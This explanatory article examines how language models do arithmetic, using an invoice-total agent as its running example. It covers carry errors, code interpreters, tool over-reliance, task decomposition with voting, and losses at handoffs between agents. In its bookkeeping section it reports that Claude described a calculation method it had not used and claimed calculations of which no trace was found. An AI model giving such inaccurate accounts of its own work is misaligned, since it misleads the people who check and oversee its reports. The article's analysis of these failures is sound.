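When tests show that the invoice agent sometimes gets the total wrong, the obvious fix is to have it write a program to calculate it. This removes nearly all calculation errors, but the agent can still make mistakes in the rest of the job.

### How a network adds

Interpretability researchers, who examine a model's internal activity to work out how it computes, have found that models don't add the way schools teach. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the answer, another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. If the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than 5, only one number fits both.

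Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent a number as a position on several circles at once, together with a position along a line. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so 36 and 56 are at the same point on the 10-circle because both end in 6. To add two numbers, the network in effect turns each circle like the hand of a clock:

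| Circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The 100-circle would be enough for this sum if the network could read it exactly. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, suggests that large circles are imprecise and that small ones help separate nearby numbers. For example, the 2-circle distinguishes 95 from 94 and 96. Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B does these small sums in parallel in one part of the network, and uses the same part to calculate which month comes six months after August.

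Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their account by replacing a model's internal values with ones calculated from the circles and the line, which preserved much of the information the model needed for the right answer. But the models' method of adding is not fully reliable even for small numbers. On sums of two numbers below 100, Llama 3.1 8B was right 98.0% of the time and the older GPT-J 80.5%.

### Why accuracy falls as numbers grow

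Long sums add the problem of carrying. A model writes the total from left to right, so it has to know whether to carry into a column before it has written the columns to the right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. The model, however, works with Φ + ε, where ε is random noise.

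For the three invoices used earlier (£1,240, £3,615 and £2,480), the carry into the thousands column depends on Φ = 12/10 + 13/100 + 5/1000 = 1.335, so the carry is 1. A little noise would not change that. If Φ were 1.995, noise of 0.005 would turn the carry into 2 and make the total £1,000 too high.

Wen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers with Qwen3-4B. The model's errors clustered where Φ was close to a whole number, as the theory predicts. Simple classifiers could read the correct digit from the model's internal activity when the model wrote a wrong one. The error often came at the last step, when the model already had the parts of the right answer.

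Larger models make similar mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Without code, every model became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of error accounted for 63% of GPT-5's mistakes, 88% of Claude's and 92% of Gemini's. In one, the model misaligned the two numbers, as if one had extra zeros. In the other, it carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when a column added up to 10. Φ is close to 1 in these columns when two numbers are added, so the carrying errors fit the theory of Wen and colleagues.

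About a fifth of columns are borderline in this way. The earlier formula for slips, (1 − p)ⁿ, matched the models' carrying errors fairly well when p was the chance of getting one borderline column wrong and n was the number of borderline columns. If p is 1%, a 75-digit sum with 15 borderline columns would have no carrying errors 86% of the time.

Multiplication gets harder faster. Two n-digit numbers have n² pairs of digits to multiply, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out, and the middle digits of the answer depend on many of them. Number the digits of a and b from the right, starting at 0. Digit k of the product is

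cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10,

where sₖ is the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, and rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous position. For 12 × 34, s₀ is 8, s₁ is 6 + 4 = 10 and s₂ is 3, so after carrying 1 the product is 408. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right already depends on ten pairs.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on such products. Ordinary training gave less than 1% accuracy, even in a larger network, because the networks never learned the middle digits. When the training data included the intermediate steps at first and then gradually removed them, a network with only two layers reached 100%. The small network was therefore capable of multiplying, but ordinary training did not teach it how. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*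 (2026) attributes the difficulty to the way the digits are laid out, since each step of long multiplication on paper needs only two digits and a carry. Under either explanation, models could improve without tools.

### What current models manage without tools

Models have improved a good deal at arithmetic. In June 2026, *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test that its pseudonymous author keeps updating, reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got seven multiplications right in all five attempts at each. The hardest multiplied two nine-digit numbers. No model was marked correct on that one in May 2025, but a rounding error had made the expected answer wrong, so the test may have rejected correct answers.

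A model's accuracy at arithmetic depends heavily on whether it is allowed to write out its working. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared reasoning settings, counting an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits matched. GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. Even with maximal reasoning, it got only 73.8% of averages and 34.4% of standard deviations right. Both calculations combine many small operations, as an invoice total does.

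Even a strong model can get ordinary amounts wrong when it doesn't write out its working. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on every multiplication of two whole numbers up to a growing limit. The model made no mistakes up to 126 × 126, but then answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, when the correct answer is 10,414. That error would make an invoice for 127 hours of labour at £82 an hour £100 too low.

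### Moving the sum into a program

To use code, the invoice agent reads the 30 invoices and writes a short program as part of a tool call:

```python
from decimal import Decimal

# invoice number, net amount, special VAT rule?
invoices = [
    ("A-101", Decimal("1240.00"), False),
    ("A-102", Decimal("3615.00"), False),
    ("A-103", Decimal("2480.00"), True),
    # ... 27 more invoices
]

net = sum(amount for _, amount, _ in invoices)
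taxable = sum(amount for _, amount, special in invoices if not special)
vat = round(taxable * Decimal("0.20"), 2)

print(len(invoices), net, vat, net + vat)
```

The scaffold passes the program to an interpreter, which runs it in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the firm's other systems. The interpreter prints

```
30 48260.00 6852.00 55112.00
```

and the scaffold adds this line to the prompt. The model then reads the line and copies the amounts into the JSON. It no longer has to carry a digit or keep a running total. It still has to copy 30 amounts, decide 30 times whether the special rule applies, and copy the result.

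Researchers proposed this division of labour in 2022. In both program-aided language models (Gao and colleagues) and program-of-thoughts prompting (Chen and colleagues), the model wrote a program to solve a word problem, and an interpreter computed the answer. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) describes how models in later systems alternated between reasoning and tool calls, and then learned to decide when to make a call. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models to work with an interpreter.

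Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a built-in code execution option when Bie and colleagues ran their tests. Some sandboxes, like the one in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), also keep their contents between calls. With such a sandbox, an invoice agent that finds a misread amount can correct one line and rerun the sum without retyping the other 29.

### The same model with and without code

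Code worked almost perfectly on pure addition. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system Bie and colleagues tested that stayed accurate as the numbers grew. Its few errors occurred when it didn't run code or when it miscopied the result.

On harder problems the benefit varies widely. *MathConstraint* (2026) tested models with and without Python on 329 combinatorial problems, which require finding an arrangement that meets a list of conditions. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) compared three open models on competition-style mathematics.

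| Study | Model | Change in accuracy with tools, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| *MathConstraint* | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | +52.0 (from 18.5% to 70.5%) |
| *MathConstraint* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +21.2 (from 51.7% to 72.9%) |
| *MathConstraint* | GPT-5.5 | +14.0 (from 66.9% to 80.9%) |
| *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | +10.5 |
| *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* | GPT-OSS-20B | +4.0 |
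| *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | −4.1 |

The model that lost accuracy also wrote 31% less reasoning, so it may have called tools instead of doing reasoning it needed. *IMProofBench* (2025) found that access to a code interpreter could lower results on research-level mathematics by 10%, and suggests that GPT-5 may have treated mathematical questions as programming tasks. Such losses seem to be the exception. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) found that access to the mathematics software SageMath helped every model, by 9.7 points on average.

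Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue that tools do more than prevent slips, because they let a model solve problems it otherwise could not. Their first proof uses a function whose output is a random string of m bits. A model with a tool can look the output up, while one without it can only guess. If a model with the tool produces a certain correct solution with probability p, the same model without it produces that solution with probability

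p · 2⁻ᵐ.

When m is 20, this is about a millionth of p. The proof is sound, but it concerns random strings, which nobody could work out by reasoning. It has little bearing on invoices, because a model can do a sum in writing.

Their second argument, about length, is more relevant. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, but the same checks written out in words would overflow any context window. This is also why models that could not list the moves for a large Tower of Hanoi could write a program that solves it. The invoice agent gains less unless its program can read the amounts from a file. Otherwise the agent has to write the amounts into the program, and 300 invoices need ten times as many lines of data as 30.

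Lin and Xu also compared Qwen3-8B with a version trained to use Python, giving each 256 attempts at 512 very hard competition problems. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only by the version with Python, and 1.8% only by the version without it. Even on the problems that depended least on computation, the version with Python was about 9 points ahead. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, which only that version received. Solving a problem once in 256 attempts is also weak evidence that a firm can rely on a single run.

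### An exact answer to the wrong question

If the model marks every invoice as `False` in the last column, the program prints a total of `57912.00`. The arithmetic is correct, but the firm overpays by the same £2,800 as before.

Few studies directly measure how often this happens, but the problems that models still fail when they can run code give some idea. With Python, GPT-5.5 still failed 19.1% of the problems in *MathConstraint*. Python rarely gets a calculation wrong, so in most of these failures the model must have mistranslated the conditions, chosen a search that was too slow, or mishandled the result. In the engineering designs described earlier, at most 9% of the errors were calculation errors, so perfect arithmetic would have left most of them.

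A program may also establish less than the question requires. Checking a formula on a million numbers, for example, doesn't prove it for all of them. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that models had replaced a derivation with the output of code in more than half of the mathematical solutions selected as high-risk. This is not an estimate for solutions in general.

### Missed and needless calls

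Code can't help if the model doesn't run it. Granite 4 Small, discussed in the first section, had a Python tool but guessed a total from a table. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in fields such as finance, medicine and law. Some tasks required a tool and had answers the models were unlikely to guess, while others could be answered without one. Soni separately counted skipped calls, ignored results, invented results and needless calls. The best model used its tools cleanly 86.33% of the time.

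Two models with similar overall scores can have opposite faults. Llama 3.1 models tended to call a tool whether or not they needed one. On tasks that needed no tool, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B differed by 89 percentage points in accuracy. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated its need for tools. Several models called a calculator for nearly every sum, even when the call was unnecessary and did more harm than good.

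The models may already have the information they need to decide whether to call a tool. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a simple classifier used six models' internal activity, before they had written anything, to predict whether a task needed a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, it correctly identified which was which 89–96% of the time, much better than the models' own written judgements. Using this signal to steer the models reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

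The building firm has an easier decision than a general assistant. It should require code for every batch, because an unnecessary program run costs it almost nothing, while skipping a needed run can cost thousands of pounds. The scaffold can enforce this by rejecting any total without a matching program run.

### When the model and the tool disagree

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, secretly corrupted the results that tools returned to 14 models. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the false results from each kind of tool, including the code interpreter, and 68.0% of those from web search. False results often replaced correct answers that the models had given without tools. In some cases, a model's reasoning included doubts about the false result, and even the correct answer.

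Models also often make the opposite mistake of following their own reasoning instead of a tool's output. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) used a language model to audit more than 32,000 cases of mathematical reasoning with tools. In 40–60% of the wrong answers, the audited model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output, and in more than half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning.

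Telling models to trust tools more, or to trust them less, is therefore not enough. An interpreter hardly ever makes an arithmetic error, so corrupted results from one are artificial, but a faulty program can run just as smoothly as a correct one and print a wrong number. If the agent expects about £55,000 and the program prints £5,511.20, it should look for a mistake in the program instead of choosing between the two numbers.

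Even when code returns a correct result, the model can misread it or fail to use it. *PRIOR* (2026) used GPT-6.1-Sol to judge whether a model correctly interpreted and used the results its code returned. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, changing the model's training before reinforcement learning raised the share judged correct from 41.9% to 71.3%. This error is easy to prevent for the invoices, because the scaffold can copy the printed total into the JSON without involving the model.

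### What a bookkeeper can check

When a model adds without code, its explanation is poor evidence of the method it used. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, but Anthropic had observed a different method inside the network. On a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that Anthropic found no trace of. When the model uses code instead, the program does the calculation, and this fix can be checked because anyone can read the program and rerun it.

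The firm can also test the program separately from the model. Given two invented invoices for £100 each, one under the special rule, the program should print VAT of 20.00 and a total of 220.00. If it prints 40.00 and 240.00, it has not applied the rule. The first number in the real output, 30, shows that no invoice is missing, provided the model has not entered one twice. Once the formulas pass these tests, the firm can keep them fixed and let the agent supply only the list.

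Rerunning or testing the program won't show that A-103 was really for £2,840, or that the roofing job on another invoice falls under the special rule. Those errors are in the list, where the model copied numbers from the documents and recorded whether the tax rule applied as `True` or `False`. Someone who knows the VAT rule still has to check the last column, but they can now check 30 separate decisions, each next to an invoice number, whereas the agent's original answer gave only a total.

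## Does splitting a task into smaller steps remove the failure?

Even if a program does the sum, the invoice agent still has to copy 30 amounts and make 30 tax decisions. The firm could split up this work too, by giving each invoice to a separate call to the model and having the program combine the results. Researchers call this decomposition. Each call needs less reasoning than the whole batch, includes no irrelevant invoices, and returns one line that a bookkeeper can check on its own.

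In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues proposed least-to-most prompting, an early method of splitting tasks. The model breaks a problem into simpler subproblems, then solves them in order, using each answer to help with the next. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) point out in *LEAD* that this typically happened within a single reply, so all the model's earlier working stayed in its context. Newer systems often start a fresh call for each part and pass on only the information that part needs.

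### Why separate steps make voting useful

Splitting a task doesn't by itself make any step more accurate. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, it completes all 20 with probability 0.97²⁰, or 54%, whether it makes one call or 20. But once the steps are separate, the software can run each step several times and keep the majority answer. With three independent attempts and an error rate of e, the majority is wrong only if two or three attempts are wrong, which has a probability of

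3e²(1 − e) + e³.

If an agent attempts each step three times and takes the majority result, a 3% error rate per step falls to 0.26%, assuming errors are independent. The chance of completing all 20 steps correctly rises from 54% to about 95%. Attempting the whole task three times and voting on the final result would raise it only to 57%.

*The Six Sigma Agent* uses the same arithmetic to argue that five votes can reduce a 5% error rate to about 0.1%. It assumes that the attempts fail independently because each has a different random seed. That is reasonable for errors like misreading a digit, but changing the seed won't help if the task needs a tax rule that the model never learned.

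Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, show what happens when attempts fail together. Let ρ be the probability that all attempts at a step share one outcome, right or wrong. The majority of three is then wrong with probability

ρe + (1 − ρ)(3e²(1 − e) + e³).

| ρ | Errors per step after voting | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.81% | 85% |
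| 0.5 | 1.63% | 72% |
| 1 | 3.00% | 54% |

Extra votes shrink only the second part of the formula, so with ρ at 0.5, even unlimited votes would raise the chance of success to just 74%.

### How often attempts share an error

Repeated answers from one model often share errors, so agreement among them can be weak evidence that they are correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

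Different models share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes, which may explain part of the gap between the majority vote and the best model.

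A vote also cannot select a right answer that no model gave. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on competition mathematics, and all of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems, so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8%.

Choosing models from different developers seems to help only a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used the internal activity of 15 open models to judge whether statements were true. On average, 9.8% of the false statements were judged true for both models in a pair from the same family, and 8.9% for both models in a pair from different families. With a second way of reading the activity, the rate was slightly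 higher for different families (8.9%) than for the same family (8.4%).

Measuring models' diversity directly may work better than judging it by developer. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for measured diversity gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks than groups of similar ability. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions.

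Many of these tests used multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, where wrong answers can easily match. Random misreadings of an invoice amount would usually differ, so voting should work better there. If the agent misreads 1% of invoices at random, taking the majority of three readings for each invoice would raise the share of correct 30-invoice batches from 74% to 99%. But if the model doesn't know the special VAT rule, it will charge VAT on the roofing job in all three attempts, and the firm will still overpay.

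### A million moves without an error

The best-known success for decomposition used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle on which reasoning models' accuracy had collapsed at around eight disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made at least three calls for every move to GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that does not reason at length before answering. Each call included the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and the software passed both to the next call.

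For each move, the software kept sampling until one answer had three more votes than any other. Suppose the model is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with the right one. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Short replies had an error rate on the order of one in 1,000. At exactly that rate, the required lead makes an enormous difference:

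| Lead required | Errors per move after voting | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single reply) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Raising the required lead by one vote allows a task about 1,000 times as long, so the number of votes needed per step grows slowly with task length. Asking for many moves in each call would take far more attempts, because two attempts agree only if they match on every move.

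The software also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that the model sometimes produced long, circular analyses. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Repairing badly formatted replies instead of discarding them led to more steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. A formatting error was therefore evidence that the content might be wrong too.

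The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. This is strong evidence that models' earlier failures on this puzzle came from mistakes in carrying out the solution, since a weaker model succeeded once the software separated the steps and corrected its mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt and decided in advance what counted as a step, so the result is not evidence that the model could have planned the solution.

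The errors were unusually well suited to voting because, in two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting, and Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few moves were so much harder than the rest.

### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

On Checker Jumping, this method fails because of a few hard moves. Swapping n red checkers with n blue ones takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé also supplied the strategy and used a separate call for each move. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time. In most of these errors, it chose the right move but left one checker out of a long row of the same colour when it wrote out the new board.

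Voting lowers accuracy on a step like this, which the model usually gets wrong. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time, a majority of three independent attempts gets it right only 35% of the time. When the vote selects a board with a checker missing, the next call receives only that board and not the earlier one, so it can't restore the checker. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

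Their remedy, LEAD (lookahead-enhanced atomic decomposition), restores some of the shared context. The model predicts the next move in several separate calls, and if they all agree, the software accepts the move. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it. The software discards any sequence that contradicts a move it has already accepted. Each remaining sequence counts as a vote on the disputed move, and the process continues until one answer leads by three votes.

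Starting earlier helps because a move that is hard to make first can be easy later in a sequence. On its hardest move with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate considerably over 50 runs at each size:

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Separate steps | Separate steps with voting | LEAD |
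|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

With 13 checkers, the success rate fell to 28% when the model did not look beyond the disputed move, and to zero when the software did not combine votes on the same step from different starting positions. Combining these votes was therefore the most important part of the design.

LEAD still depends on the first predictions disagreeing. With 17 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2's 17 first predictions often agreed on a wrong board. Pushkin and Abbé increased the number of predictions to 70, and LEAD then solved 80% of the puzzles. LEAD also uses many more tokens than voting alone. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini needed about 7 million tokens to make 195 moves, compared with 1.5 million for voting.

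A simpler fix might have worked for this error. A program that counted the checkers after each move would detect that one was missing. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the board positions to make copying easier, but they didn't test this. A program could similarly check that the invoice agent's list contains each of the 30 invoice numbers exactly once.

### What a handoff loses

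In the Tower of Hanoi, the position of the disks is all the next call needs to know. Most work is less tidy, and a summary can leave out something that matters later. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this with an inequality from information theory. If Y is the right answer, C is everything a single agent has in its context, and M is a message written from C, then

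I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. In theory, then, an agent that uses its full context perfectly does at least as well as one that receives a message. Real agents don't use long contexts perfectly, which is why splitting can still help.

Let p be the accuracy of each of n steps, r the probability that a handoff preserves everything the next agent needs, and h the number of handoffs. The chance of success is roughly pⁿ · rʰ. For 20 steps with r at 98%, the results might look like this:

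| Set-up | Accuracy per step | Handoffs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, if the long context causes errors | 95% | 0 | 36% |
| One agent, if the long context does no harm | 97% | 0 | 54% |
| Four agents with five steps each | 97% | 3 | 51% |
| Twenty agents with one step each | 97% | 19 | 37% |

Four agents beat one only if the long context causes errors, and even then 20 agents barely beat one. Over a million steps, losing something in even one of every 100,000 handoffs would make failure nearly certain.

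Anchan and Sen measured both effects by having GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, keep the running balance of a ledger. Some entries reversed an earlier transaction but gave only its ID, so the model had to look up the amount in its context. In one set-up, a single conversation covered the whole ledger. In the other, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote the next agent a note listing the balance, any money on hold and the latest transactions.

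| Transactions | Final balance correct, one conversation | Final balance correct, five per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

In the single conversation, the error rate per step rose from 2.1% in the first 2,000 tokens to 68.2% beyond 36,000. These figures leave out percentage fees, which would automatically be wrong if the balance was. From the error rates and the measured losses at handoffs, Anchan and Sen calculated that splitting should help on ledgers of about ten transactions or more, but they didn't test ledgers that short. Splitting clearly helped, but a firm could not use a system that gets 10% of its ledgers right, so for a real ledger it should let a program keep the balance.

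Long contexts damage some abilities more than others. In a separate test, Anchan and Sen put up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before arithmetic problems. GPT-OSS-20B's wrong answers stayed at about 5%, but the share of replies without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5% (51 replies). In 47 of those replies, the number was right. Anchan and Sen expect repeating the format instruction next to the question to fix much of this, which would be far simpler than adding agents.

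### When more agents make the result worse

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and design. All had the same tools and total computing budget. Teams did best on financial analysis, where agents could research different sources at once. A team with a coordinator scored 63.1% on this task, compared with 34.9% for a single agent.

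In a Minecraft planning test, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The single agent scored 56.8%, and the teams scored between 17.0% and 34.6%, a relative loss of 39–70%. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work. The teams also divided a fixed budget, so each agent had fewer turns.

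Adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is imprecise, since the statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in results. The language models tested are from 2025, and a newer single agent would pass 45% on more tasks.

Tran and Kiela found no general advantage for teams of agents on questions that require several facts in sequence. Given the same number of reasoning tokens, a single agent matched or beat five kinds of team at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. Many published comparisons let teams use more tokens, so some of the reported benefit of splitting comes from extra computation.

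Even a good split helps only if the model can do the parts. Anchan and Sen cite a test in which models had to extract investors' transactions from long price tables and calculate the results. When experts designed a split with separate agents for each investor, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5, but the older GPT-4o's rose only from 22.1 to 22.6. Frameworks that automatically divided the work gained at most 6.6 points.

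*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, similarly found that scaffolds in general, whether they added agents, tools, reasoning or context, did not consistently make agents more reliable. One of the reviewed studies tested ten agents and found that neither longer reasoning nor more attempts reliably helped. With more attempts, the agents often couldn't tell which attempt had succeeded.

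In the same review, scaffolding helped most when it provided a check the model couldn't do reliably itself. GPT-4 produced acceptable travel plans only 0.6% of the time when the plans had to satisfy many constraints at once. A stronger reasoning model reached about 10%, and adding external verifiers and critics raised the best result to about 65%. Albayaydh and colleagues mostly chose papers that analyse errors, many of which tested models that are now old, so the review probably understates how well current agents do. It is more useful for its conclusion that a change aimed at a diagnosed failure is more likely to help than extra scaffolding in general.

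### Which fixes people can check

Decomposition is only one of the fixes a firm might try. The alternatives address different causes and leave different evidence behind:

| Fix | What it targets | What people can inspect | How to tell that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Slips and crowded contexts | The input and output of each part | Fewer wrong parts and more correct results, at the same token budget |
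| Retrieving documents | Knowledge the model lacks or fails to recall | The search, the passage and where the agent cites it | The error disappears with the right passage and returns without it |
| Longer thinking | Too little working before the answer | The written reasoning, if the developer shows it | More right answers on the same tasks over repeated runs |
| Rewording the prompt | An unused ability or an unclear instruction | Every changed word | More successes on new tasks, including with other wordings |
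| Fine-tuning (further training) | A missing skill or inconsistent performance | The training examples and test scores, but not the reason for a gain | Better results on unseen tasks, with no losses elsewhere |
| A stronger model | Almost any deficit | Its outputs and test scores | Better results with the same tasks and scaffold |

Retrieval is nearly as easy to check as decomposition. If the invoice agent still charges VAT on the roofing job, the bookkeeper can see whether the search found the rule. If it did, the agent misapplied the rule.

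The effect of longer reasoning is harder to judge. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step raised its accuracy by about 7 percentage points in Ding's data, but Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of nine models in which higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs. Higher effort did better in the newer ShellBench results. A firm can find out which works better for its own agent by running the same invoices at lower and higher effort.

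Anyone can see how a prompt was reworded, but it may not be clear why the new wording works. The instruction that made Granite 4 Small inspect a database before querying it was aimed at an obvious problem. If a firm instead tries 50 wordings and keeps the one that scores best, that wording may have done well only by chance on the invoices used in the test.

Fine-tuning and stronger models are the fixes whose workings are hardest to inspect, but they can remove errors that nobody has diagnosed. Albayaydh and colleagues cite tests in which models with safety training were much less likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. Testers could measure the improvement without knowing how the training had produced it. A stronger model is the only option in the table that might correct a tax error nobody at the firm knows to look for. To check whether it had,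 the firm would still need an answer key from someone who knows the rule.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

The value of inspecting a model's reasoning depends on whether that reasoning led to the answer. Sometimes it doesn't, as when Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by a method it hadn't used.

Written steps can also affect a model's answers. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into a conversation, many models made more mistakes. Whether a particular step matters therefore needs testing for each model and set-up, by changing the step and seeing whether the answer changes.

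Splitting a task into separate calls makes part of the work easier to check. In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, the next call couldn't see the previous call's reasoning and worked only from the position and move that the software passed on, so a person who checked the position was checking what the next call used. The reasoning within a call may still be misleading, but a person can check whether the move was legal without relying on it.

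The building firm can get the same benefit if each call returns only an invoice number, an amount and a tax decision, and the program calculates the total. If the bookkeeper changes the entry for A-103 from `True` to `False`, the VAT should rise by £496, which is 20% of £2,480. If the model instead wrote the tax decisions in its reasoning and stated the total itself, changing one of them might leave the total the same, which would show that the model had not used that decision to calculate it.
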